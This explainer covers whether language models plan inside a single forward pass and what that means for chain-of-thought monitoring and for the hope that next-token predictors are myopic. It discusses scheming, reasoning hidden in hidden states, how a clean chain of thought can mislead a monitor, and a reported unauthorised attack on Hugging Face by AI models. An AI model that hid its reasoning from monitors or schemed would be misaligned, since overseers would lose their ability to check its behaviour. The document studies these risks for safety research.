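# Planning inside a language model's forward pass: what it means for chain-of-thought monitoring and for myopia

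## What is a forward pass, and why does it matter what a model can work out inside one?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token takes one run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass. Part of the computation in a pass determines the next token, and part can prepare for later ones. The network may represent a goal, or a word it has not yet written, and use that representation to select the tokens that lead there. This is forward-pass planning, and it happens in long lists of numbers that nobody can read the way they read a sentence.

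Safety researchers care about what a language model can compute inside a forward pass, before it writes anything, because two reassuring ideas rest on assumptions about it. One is that people can follow a model's reasoning because the model writes it out. The other is that a system built to predict the next token has no goals beyond that token and so is unlikely to scheme. Examining those assumptions requires a rough understanding of how the model works.

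### From text to hidden states and back

Nearly all frontier models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the variant behind today's chatbots, which gives every possible next token a probability based on the tokens so far. The text is first split into tokens, and the network looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the numbers. The list for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Gaperon, an open model based on Meta's LLaMA design, for example, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026).

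A layer makes two additions to the hidden state. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), lightly adapted, the state $h$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The feed-forward part works on each token's state separately, while attention brings in information from earlier tokens. For each token, attention computes weights over that token and all the earlier ones, then uses them to add a mixture of information from their hidden states one layer below. In "Marie lost her keys, so she", attention lets the state at "she" pick up information from "Marie". Attention never uses later tokens, so the states of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. The computer therefore stores what attention needs from them in a "KV cache" and reuses it in every later pass.

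After the last layer, the network turns the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The system then draws one token from that distribution, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the end of the text, and the next pass begins.

### Up, right, and down only through a token

Attention in each layer reads from the layer below. The table below shows how this limits a toy transformer with three layers that is given the prompt "The cat sat" and writes "on". Each cell lists what the network can use at that point.

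| | The | cat | sat | on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | unused | unused | the system samples "on" | the system samples the next token |
| **Layer 3** | layer 2 of The | layer 2 of The, cat | layer 2 of The, cat, sat | layer 2 of The, cat, sat, on |
| **Layer 2** | layer 1 of The | layer 1 of The, cat | layer 1 of The, cat, sat | layer 1 of The, cat, sat, on |
| **Layer 1** | input of The | inputs of The, cat | inputs of The, cat, sat | inputs of The, cat, sat, on |
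| **Input** | prompt | prompt | prompt | the token sampled above "sat" |

Information moves up a column, or up and to the right into a later one. It moves down only in the bottom right corner, where the sampled token re-enters as input. No cell lists layer 3 of "sat" as an input, so whatever the network works out there reaches the rest of the text only through the choice of the word "on".

More layers can use a result from layer 1 of "sat". Layer 2 of "on" can read it, and so can layer 2 of every later token, without the result appearing in the text. Hidden information can therefore outlast the pass that produced it, but it cannot return to layer 1 for more processing. In the toy model, only layers 2 and 3 can use it.

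From this one can count. Every move from cell to cell climbs one layer, so the longest unbroken chain of computation has as many moves as the model has layers, however long the text is. To go further, the chain has to come down through a sampled token and start again from the bottom. A 32-layer model that needs a chain of 320 layer-moves must spread it over at least ten passes, and the chain crosses nine tokens on the way. (A layer is not a step of reasoning, and how many such steps fit into 32 layers is a separate matter.)

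The token passed from one forward pass to the next also carries little information. *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast from April 2025, puts the capacity of a token at log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits, for a vocabulary of about 100,000. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, nearly four thousand times as much. A network will not use all of that storage space, but the gap is still large.

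### How training shapes what a model writes

Training comes in stages, and the first is pretraining. Developers take a very large body of text and adjust the network's weights, the numbers that fix what each layer does, so that the model gives high probability to each token in light of the ones before it. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole text is a product of such predictions:

$$P(\text{text}) = \prod_{k} P(\text{token } k \mid \text{all tokens before it})$$

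Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one score for each token. Since the text already exists, the network can train on all positions at once. Given "This is an example", it predicts "is" from "This" and "an" from "This is" in the same run. Pretraining also teaches the model to use words roughly as people do, because this helps it predict human writing.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model writes a whole response, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Sometimes the score reflects what human raters prefer. For reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, it often reflects only whether the answer is right, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers who train this way don't score the chain of thought, so training shapes it only through the answers it leads to. This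 helps anyone who wants to read the chain of thought, because the model gets no reward for making its reasoning look harmless, but the model also gets no reward for keeping that reasoning in plain English. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, judge that pretraining still shapes the chain of thought more than reasoning training does, and warn that a large increase in reasoning training could change that.

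### Why long reasoning has to surface

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base a safety argument on this architecture in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They reason that causing severe harm typically requires advanced capabilities such as planning and sustained problem-solving, which need working memory to store intermediate results. In a transformer, any long enough series of dependent steps must at some point use the chain of thought as that memory, because nothing else carries results from late layers back to early ones. So for sufficiently difficult tasks, some of the reasoning has to appear in text, and people can understand that text by default because pretraining leaves models in the habit of writing in ordinary language.

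"Long" here refers to serial computation, in which steps must come one after another because each needs the result of the last. A thousand clerks could check a thousand names against a list at the same time, but extra clerks don't help in a treasure hunt, where each clue gives the location of the next. A forward pass is very good at parallel work like checking names, but limited at serial work like following clues. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express that limit as a number, which they call opaque serial depth.

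Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because it guarantees only that some reasoning passes through the text. The incriminating part could stay in the hidden states while the visible part looks innocent, and a model might in principle give its tokens private meanings. Some harmful actions also take little reasoning. An agent with permission to delete a database, for example, does not need a long chain of thought to delete it. Whether the worst harms require hard reasoning at all remains an open question, particularly once people routinely give AI systems high-stakes tasks.

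A model might write its reasoning down for two reasons. One is that the bottleneck prevents it from doing the task otherwise, just as few adults can multiply two six-digit numbers without paper. The other is a tendency to write out steps it could have skipped, as many adults mutter the steps when adding 38 and 47, even though most can do it in their heads. A monitor, meaning a person or another model that reads the chain of thought for signs of unwanted behaviour, benefits either way. But a penalty on long chains of thought may train the tendency out, or a model that knows it is under observation may override it. A clean chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong when the model didn't need to write. Monitoring is more reliable when the writing is necessary, since the model cannot drop it without failing at the task. Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows how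 much of the monitoring that has worked so far depended on necessity and how much on tendency.

However, whether a model must write out its reasoning for a task depends on what it can do in a single pass. If a newer model can finish in its hidden states what an older one had to write out, writing it out becomes optional, and a monitor reading the chain of thought is no longer guaranteed to see that reasoning. This can happen without any change to the architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) names better pretraining as one cause and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

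Architecture can also affect how much a model works out in one forward pass. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of GPT-6 Astra, the most prominent current model, uses recurrent depth, meaning the network runs a hidden state through the same block of layers several times before it emits a token. OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Sebastian Raschka, who wrote a long explainer on such models in September 2026, the month OpenAI released Astra, thinks the report is probably true but notes that OpenAI had not confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did say that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which is equally consistent with looping and with a larger number of ordinary layers. In December 2026,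 draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* still described Astra only as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

Looping of this kind weakens the argument less than some of the coverage implied. It effectively makes the stack taller, so more reasoning fits into a pass. But from one token to the next, information can still return from the top of the stack to the bottom only through a sampled token, and Astra still writes a chain of thought. A model that fed its final hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a token, would remove that bottleneck.

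### What hangs on it

AI companies already try to keep their models' reasoning readable. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says that a core goal of its research is to preserve chain-of-thought monitorability (how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from the text). Several of its models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation in July 2026, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened. Some researchers want to go further and base a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) on such monitoring. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), developers would then have to establish that their models cannot cause catastrophes "through single forward passes alone".

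Planning inside a pass bears on that condition. Suppose a model reviews a colleague's code, and its hidden states already encode the verdict "approve" before it writes anything. The review may then read like an assessment when it was really written to reach that verdict, and a monitor would see only the text. How worrying this is depends on how much such a plan can contain. Choosing a single word in advance is fairly harmless, but a strategy with several dependent stages would be serious. According to the bottleneck argument, such a strategy should be hard to fit into one pass.

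The second hope is that models will have no motive to scheme. Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate, and it usually involves behaving well now to gain something later. Pretraining scores each prediction separately, so it might produce a myopic network, one that aims only to predict the next token. Such a network would have no reason to give up accuracy now for influence later, so it would not scheme. Forward-pass planning casts doubt on this hope, because a network that prepares for a word ten tokens away is not working only on the next token. But the network may have no goal about the future and may prepare for that word only because it will have to predict it too. Planning also contradicts only some senses of "myopic". Reinforcement learning further complicates the hope because it scores whole responses, so a model can earn reward for what an early token makes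 possible much later.

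## Do language models choose words before they write them?

Rhyming verse is a good place to look for planning, because a rhyme constrains a word long before the model writes it. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," a model has to end the next line with a rhyme for "grab it", and the whole line has to make sense. It could improvise, writing any plausible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

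*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, plans its rhymes or improvises them. When the model completed a couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", the researchers found a representation of "rabbit" in its hidden states at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise.

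### Finding a word in the hidden states

A single neuron in the feed-forward part of a layer often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to tell what the model is representing. The Anthropic team therefore trained a transcoder, a separate network that approximates the feed-forward parts using different units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers call these units features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature might respond to the word "rabbit", and another to words that end in an "it" sound.

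Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the equations for a transcoder that covers a single layer. It takes the input $h$ of the feed-forward part, computes the feature strengths $z$, and uses them to reconstruct the output $\hat{y}$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ until $\hat{y}$ is close to the layer's real output and most entries of $z$ are zero. To test what a feature does, a researcher changes its strength, which turns $z$ into $z'$, and adds the difference $W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$ to the real layer's output while the model runs. The more elaborate transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer.

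Researchers can then trace which features strengthen which others to produce a given word. The trace describes the imitation, which differs from Claude in places and copies Claude's attention weights without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat each trace as a hypothesis and test it by strengthening or suppressing features in Claude and seeing what it writes.

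### The rabbit at the line break

The trace for "rabbit" starts at the end of the first line. The token "it" activates features for its sound, which activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These word features appear on the newline token, the last token before the model starts writing the second line. Several forward passes later, they promote "rabbit" at the end of that line.

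Changing those features at the newline changed the poem, as it should if the trace is right. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, and the words before it changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The team then suppressed both words and injected "green", using a feature from a different poem. The model wrote lines that ended in "green", although "green" does not rhyme with "grab it".

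To see how often this works, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the new line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light,", Claude had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The 70% figure measures only whether the line ended in the injected word, and some lines led up to that word awkwardly, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude.

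The word "like" in the original couplet is better evidence that the planned word influences the words before it. In the trace, the "rabbit" features at the newline promote features for comparisons, which promote "like". When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model switched to a phrasing that leads to "habit". So Claude wrote a comparison partly because it planned to end the line with "rabbit".

The team also tried the "green" intervention at other tokens, one at a time, but only the intervention at the newline changed the ending. One reason is that the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline, so there is nothing to suppress at other tokens. Injecting "green" elsewhere probably failed because attention from later tokens does not retrieve plan information from those positions.

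Claude may not always plan words in advance. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the transcoder missed the features or the model did not plan.

### What counts as planning

Other researchers had already predicted a model's later words from its hidden states, and some of them called this planning. Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen also worked on the Claude study) argue that such predictions are not enough to show planning. Suppose a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from hidden states, could predict its output many tokens ahead, but continuing that sequence takes no planning. A probe can also pick up information in the hidden states that the model never uses.

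They therefore define planning by what a representation causes. Given an input of $n$ tokens, a model engages in forward-pass planning, which they call latent planning, if it has a representation of a future word or concept $t$ that does both of the following:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write $t$ at position $n + k$, where $k > 1$, so $t$ has to lie beyond the next token.
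- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that make room for $t$.

The second condition excludes many cases in which a model represents a word before writing it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" at once, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would write "is" in between whatever the capital was, so it did not choose that word in order to reach "Austin". The "rabbit" features meet both conditions because they cause the model to write both "rabbit" and the comparison that leads up to it.

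### "An accountant"

The shortest possible plan of this kind covers two words. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". If that word were "therapist", the article would be "a". To choose the article, the model has to take account of a noun it has not written yet.

Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 prompts of this type, about professions and everyday objects, and gave them to five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (weights). All five got "a" right more than 80% of the time, but that shows little, since "a" is the more common article and the two smallest models wrote it every time. On prompts that needed "an", accuracy rose with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80%.

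Inside that model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", before the article. They feed into features that raise the probability of "an". Where a model had correctly written "an", the researchers set the planning features to zero, and "an" became less likely. Where it had failed to write "an", they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more likely. Multiplying them also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests they have a weaker version of the same mechanism. Boosting random features did not help. On prompts that needed "a", neither change had much effect, presumably because the model writes "a" by default.

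There are two less interesting explanations. The "accountant" features might promote "an" directly, because the two words have similar representations at the model's output. When the researchers tested this by boosting the planning features while freezing all the others, the effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate features. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case it would have nothing to plan. This is harder to believe for a second test, in which models completed sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1" or "are 3". The verb depends on a number that the model has yet to write, and Hanna and Ameisen found similar planning features there. Smaller models could do the subtraction but still write "there are 1 dog", so they lacked the planning.

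This ability is inconsistent. In a Spanish version, where the article "el" or "la" depends on the gender of the noun that follows, no model got "la" right more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found few planning features. They conclude that models learn to plan case by case, starting with cases common in the training text, and have no general planning mechanism.

### The same models write couplets mostly by improvising

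Hanna and Ameisen then gave the Qwen3 models the first lines of 985 couplets to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting words that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". It usually rhymed the way Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to. The model starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line. The model retrieves the sound it needs from there and picks a word to match.

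The researchers tested for both kinds of planning by suppressing the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strongly boosting those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then ended the second line on the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. This is forward planning because a representation at the end of the first line determined a word many tokens later.

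The words in between also changed, but they didn't lead up to the new rhyme. The researchers tested this by removing the last word from the altered and original lines, then steering the model towards the new rhyme as it finished them. It produced that rhyme equally often for both sets of lines. Without steering, it still finished nearly 60% of the altered lines with the original rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that "even large models seldom plan far ahead" in couplets, although the largest model they tested has only 14 billion parameters.

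The researchers did find signs of planning over a few words. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted features of this kind while a model continued simple children's stories, the model sometimes adapted a whole phrase to fit the boosted word, and larger models did this more. But they found such features in only a small minority of couplets.

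### Steering 23 open models

Outsiders cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, and transcoders are expensive to train. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a cheaper method to test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They collected first lines for ten groups of rhyming words, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and recorded the hidden state near the end of each line. The difference between two groups' average states gives a steering vector:

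$$s = 1.5 \times (\bar{h}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{h}_{\text{-ing}})$$

They then added this vector to the hidden state of one token in a new line ending in "-ing" and let the model continue. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B (9 billion parameters) normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

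In nearly all the models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines ended in the original one. This is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. Steering worked in every model when Maar and colleagues applied it to the last word of the first line, but that word's hidden state already contains information about its own sound. Changing the state at "wing" to resemble "light" may do little more than make the model process the first line as if it ended in "light". A model that didn't plan, and only looked back for a rhyme when it reached the end of the second line, would respond the same way.

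Their test of backward planning avoids this problem. They took the second lines that the models had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model supply a new ending. The model no longer had a first line to rhyme with, but it still returned to the original rhyme more often than chance in all 23 models, so the remaining words must have favoured that rhyme. The subject of the poem could explain part of this, since a line about a bird may suggest "sing" even when nothing has to rhyme. But lines that a model had written while steered towards a new rhyme favoured that rhyme about as strongly, although the first line was still about the same subject.

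Maar and colleagues also steered models' answers to questions like "What large mammal is endangered?", using pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". Steering at the end of the question changed how often the models gave each noun. In all 23 models, it also shifted the article before the noun in the right direction. This extends the "an accountant" result to models with as little as 1 billion parameters, although here too the models only have to plan past one word, the article.

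A smaller experiment checked whether a single representation influenced both the verb and the number. Gemma 3 27B was given a prompt in which 4 of 7 keys were lost, and had to complete "Now there". The correct continuation is "are 3", but steering towards "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. To test whether the verb alone had led the model to write "1", the researchers inserted "is" without steering. The model never wrote "1", so the steering must have affected the number separately. But this prompt was unusually responsive to steering, which changed the number in fewer than one case in ten across the whole test.

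The study also shows how a rhyme gets from one line to the next. Each attention layer has several heads, each with its own weights over earlier tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, two heads carry most of the rhyme information, and they attend only to the last word of the first line and the newline after it. In four couplets, giving these two heads the outputs they had under steering reproduced 59 to 93% of the steering effect. If Claude has similar heads, that would explain why injecting "green" at other tokens did nothing. The heads mattered mainly near the end of the second line, so the plan seems to affect only that line's last few words.

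The plan in these models is also less specific than a single word like "rabbit", and may be closer to "something in -ight". Steering towards one word, "night" or "light", changed that word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards a whole group of rhymes had a larger effect.

### Information a model holds but does not use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared what hidden states contain with what the model uses. Ma and Rui first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word of the second line from the hidden state at the newline, about eight tokens earlier. The probes worked well for the largest models in all three families tested (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3). On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The information at the newline also grew with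 model size. In Gemma 3, probes at the newline beat probes one token later by 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and by 38 at 27 billion.

The researchers then tested whether the models used this information, with a technique called activation patching. Two prompts are identical except that the first line ends in "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. The researchers run the "fear" prompt, save the hidden states at one token, and insert them at the same token while the model continues the "fright" prompt. If the model now writes "and hoped that someone would appear", the inserted states determined the rhyme. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced one token's states at every layer.

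| Model | Last word of the first line | Newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the newline. In that model, the last word of the first line controlled the rhyme up to about layer 30 of 62, and the newline controlled it after that. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 did most of the copying from the word to the newline. The other models had the same information at the newline, and in the largest of them a probe could read it easily, but replacing it had almost no effect on the rhyme. In those models, later tokens got the rhyme directly from "fright".

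A model could hold information that it never uses. For example, attention carries the sound of the preceding word to the newline. Because that sound determines the rhyme, a probe can use it to predict a good deal about the next line's ending, whether or not the model has planned anything. A successful probe therefore shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene on it.

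Even the result for Gemma 3 27B doesn't show planning in the strict sense. It shows that the model uses information at the newline to produce the rhyme, but Ma and Rui didn't measure whether the model chooses the words before the rhyme so that it will fit. Their patching results also come from only five pairs of prompts. Patching the single best layer changed 63% of the rhymes, with a confidence interval from 48 to 78%.

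### A replication that found the effect in a different place

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the Claude experiment on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using publicly available transcoders. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for an early decision that later layers do not correct. In one poem, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for the "about" rhyme and injected "around" at each token in turn.

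As in Claude, the intervention worked at only one position, but here that position was the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyming word. The probability of "around" rose to 46% there and stayed near 0.00000005 everywhere else. Of 136 combinations of poem and injected rhyme in the Gemma model, 95 showed their strongest effect at that token. An intervention there changes only the next word, so it cannot show that the model planned ahead. The definition requires $k > 1$, and here $k$ is 1. The first version of the paper called the position a "planning site", as Lindsey and colleagues had done for Claude's newline. In a corrected version from July 2026, Jacopin renames it a "commitment site" and reports that intervening at the newline has no effect in either model.

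Jacopin also tried six simpler methods on the Gemma model, including steering vectors much like those of Maar and colleagues, and none could redirect a rhyme. They probably failed because Jacopin applied them at the last token before the answer. Maar and colleagues got their results by steering at the end of the previous line, where the rhyme sound comes from.

### Why the experiments disagree

The sharpest disagreement is about Qwen3. Maar and colleagues report backward planning in every model they tested, including several Qwen3 models, whereas Hanna and Ameisen found hardly any when Qwen3 models wrote couplets. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and checked whether the second line alone made its rhyme more likely than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and checked whether the altered words made the new rhyme more likely. The first test is easier to pass. A phrase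 such as "bathed in a golden" could pass it by making "light" slightly more likely, yet fail the second, because a model given the first line will rhyme with it whatever the phrase suggests. The two results can therefore both be right if Qwen3 models prepare for a rhyme only slightly, and mostly in the last few words before it.

Size accounts for some of the other differences. Within a family, larger models generally rhyme better and respond more to interventions on planned words. Maar and colleagues also found more planning after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. But size does not explain which models keep a rhyme at the newline. Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B and Claude 3.5 Haiku do, but Llama 3.1 70B does not, and nobody has identified what causes this difference. A model could also plan without using the newline, by keeping the plan at the last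 word before it. Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse that word in Claude, so Claude may keep a plan there too.

The best-established claim is that models choose an article or a verb to suit the word after it, since two groups found this with different methods and in several model families. There is also good evidence that models lean towards a rhyme as they approach it. Only the Claude experiments show a model settling on particular words at the start of a line and shaping the line to reach one of them. Those experiments used a small number of poems, and outsiders can't repeat them on the same model.

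All of these models are also well behind the frontier of late 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, and the largest open model in the tests has 70 billion parameters. If planning keeps increasing with scale, GPT-6 Astra and its competitors probably plan more, but none of these experiments tested them.

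## How far ahead do hidden plans reach?

When a model plans a rhyme, it plans at most one line ahead. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a plan that covered all of them would matter much more to anyone monitoring that reasoning. Researchers look for such plans by trying to predict, from early hidden states, what a model will conclude, how long it will reason and which words it will use. They can often predict the conclusion when the question is easy, but rarely the reasoning that leads to it.

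### Reading ahead with Tele-Lens

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, built a probe called Tele-Lens and applied it throughout the chain of thought. It is a small adapter that converts one hidden state $h$ into a form that the model's own output layer $L$ can read:

$$\tilde{h} = \text{GeLU}\big((h + e_\delta)A\big)B, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(\tilde{h}L)$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the hidden state to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function, and $B$ expands the result back to the hidden state's original size. The vector $e_\delta$ specifies how many tokens ahead the adapter should predict. Training adjusts $A$, $B$ and $e_\delta$ but leaves the model unchanged. To predict the final answer, the researchers drop $e_\delta$. To predict the length of the reasoning, they replace the output layer with one that gives a single number.

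They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which they trained on the test tasks with reinforcement learning so that it would reason briefly and decisively. They treat the Qwen2.5 model as an upper bound on planning, although a larger model with the same training might well plan more.

The 12 tasks ranged from general knowledge to mathematics, logic puzzles and problems that need an explicit procedure. Parity, the simplest of the procedural tasks, asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Both models counted through the sequence in their chains of thought. With one digit still to count, Tele-Lens gave the correct answer a probability of 51% in both models, which is about chance. Immediately after the last digit, the probability was 97% for the trained model and 94% for Qwen3-32B. The whole sequence was in the prompt, so the model could have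 computed the answer one digit early, but Tele-Lens showed no sign that it had. Another task, Cycle, gives a list of links and asks whether a path connects two points. The answer again became readable only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

The exact wording of the reasoning was also hard to predict. For the trained model, the adapter's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy generally fell after that, through the eighth token, the furthest tested. The adapter could predict further ahead on Parity and Cycle, but the reasoning on those tasks follows a template. Qwen3-32B's reasoning, which is more free-form, was much less predictable.

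Predictions of the total length of the reasoning were poor on most tasks. Parity was an exception, because a longer sequence takes longer to count and the model can see how long the sequence is. Predictions failed on Cycle, where the length depends on a path the model has not yet traced. Xu and colleagues conclude that models have a "myopic horizon", meaning their hidden states mostly support the next local step.

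That conclusion depends partly on the probe. Tele-Lens reads one hidden state at a time, so it could miss a plan that a model keeps at an earlier token and retrieves through attention. On Parity and Cycle, both models did little better than chance when they had to answer without reasoning, which supports the conclusion independently of the probe. A better probe could not find an early answer if the model cannot work one out in its hidden states.

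### Small models that look several moves ahead

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch, using the GPT-3 Small architecture, and found that how far ahead the models planned depended on the task. Next-token prediction therefore does not in itself limit a model to a short planning horizon.

They avoided probes, because a probe can learn patterns of its own that the model does not represent. They compressed the hidden states for the whole prompt into one of a limited number of codes, $Z_A$, and did the same for the last-layer state at each token the model went on to write, $Z_B$. They then measured the mutual information between the two, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

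$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

On sentences from an artificial grammar, where most constraints are local, this quantity fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. In a path-finding task, the prompt listed the links of a graph in random order, and the model had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal, with two or four nodes in between. Here, however, the prompt's hidden states stayed informative about nodes later in the route. On the shorter routes, they contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might.

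Each graph had two correct routes and a decoy that shared no nodes with either. When a model wrote one correct route, its hidden states for the prompt also contained information about the other. They contained 7.60 times as much information about that other route as about the decoy when routes were short, and 1.45 times as much when routes were long. So the model represents alternatives that it does not use, but it may not be comparing them, because a network that only marked every node connected to the goal could produce a similar ratio.

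Mutual information, like a probe's accuracy, is only a correlational measure, and the method gives only averages over many prompts. Still, the study shows that a model trained only on next tokens can represent something several moves ahead when doing so helps with the task. These models were trained on a single puzzle, however, whereas a general-purpose model reasoning about an unfamiliar problem has had no such training on it.

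### Easy questions, early answers

On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and MMLU, a broad exam of mostly factual knowledge, Xu and colleagues could often use their adapter to read the final answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. They call this a "gist" rather than a plan. On almost all tasks, the early readout was less accurate than the same model's answers when it had to reply without reasoning, so the adapter had not found the result of a finished hidden calculation.

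They used the gist to decide when a model could skip its chain of thought. The adapter chooses among 20 possible answer tokens, and its uncertainty is the normalised entropy

$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i \log p_i$$

which is 0 when it is certain and 1 when all 20 are equally likely. If $\bar{H}$ fell below 0.1 at any of the first five tokens, they stopped the reasoning and had the model answer directly. Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU and none of Parity. The average over all 12 tasks was only 2.8%, and accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points. The trained model skipped 13.3% and lost 0.47 points. The reasoning was evidently unnecessary for those questions, but this doesn't mean that the model would have ignored it.

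*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). It compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of a chain of thought: a probe that pools the hidden states of all the tokens so far, a forced answer obtained by cutting the reasoning short, and a monitor, which is another model that checks whether the text has indicated an answer yet. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, but the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually.

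The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model seems to have its answer already but keeps writing as if it did not. They measured this by how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose than the probe's. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so the two accuracies rose at almost the same rate on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. For GPT-OSS the gap between the benchmarks was smaller, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping generation once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy.

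Early answers were also more common in larger models. Among DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models distilled from it, the probe's accuracy on MMLU started near chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and quickly became high for the 671-billion-parameter model.

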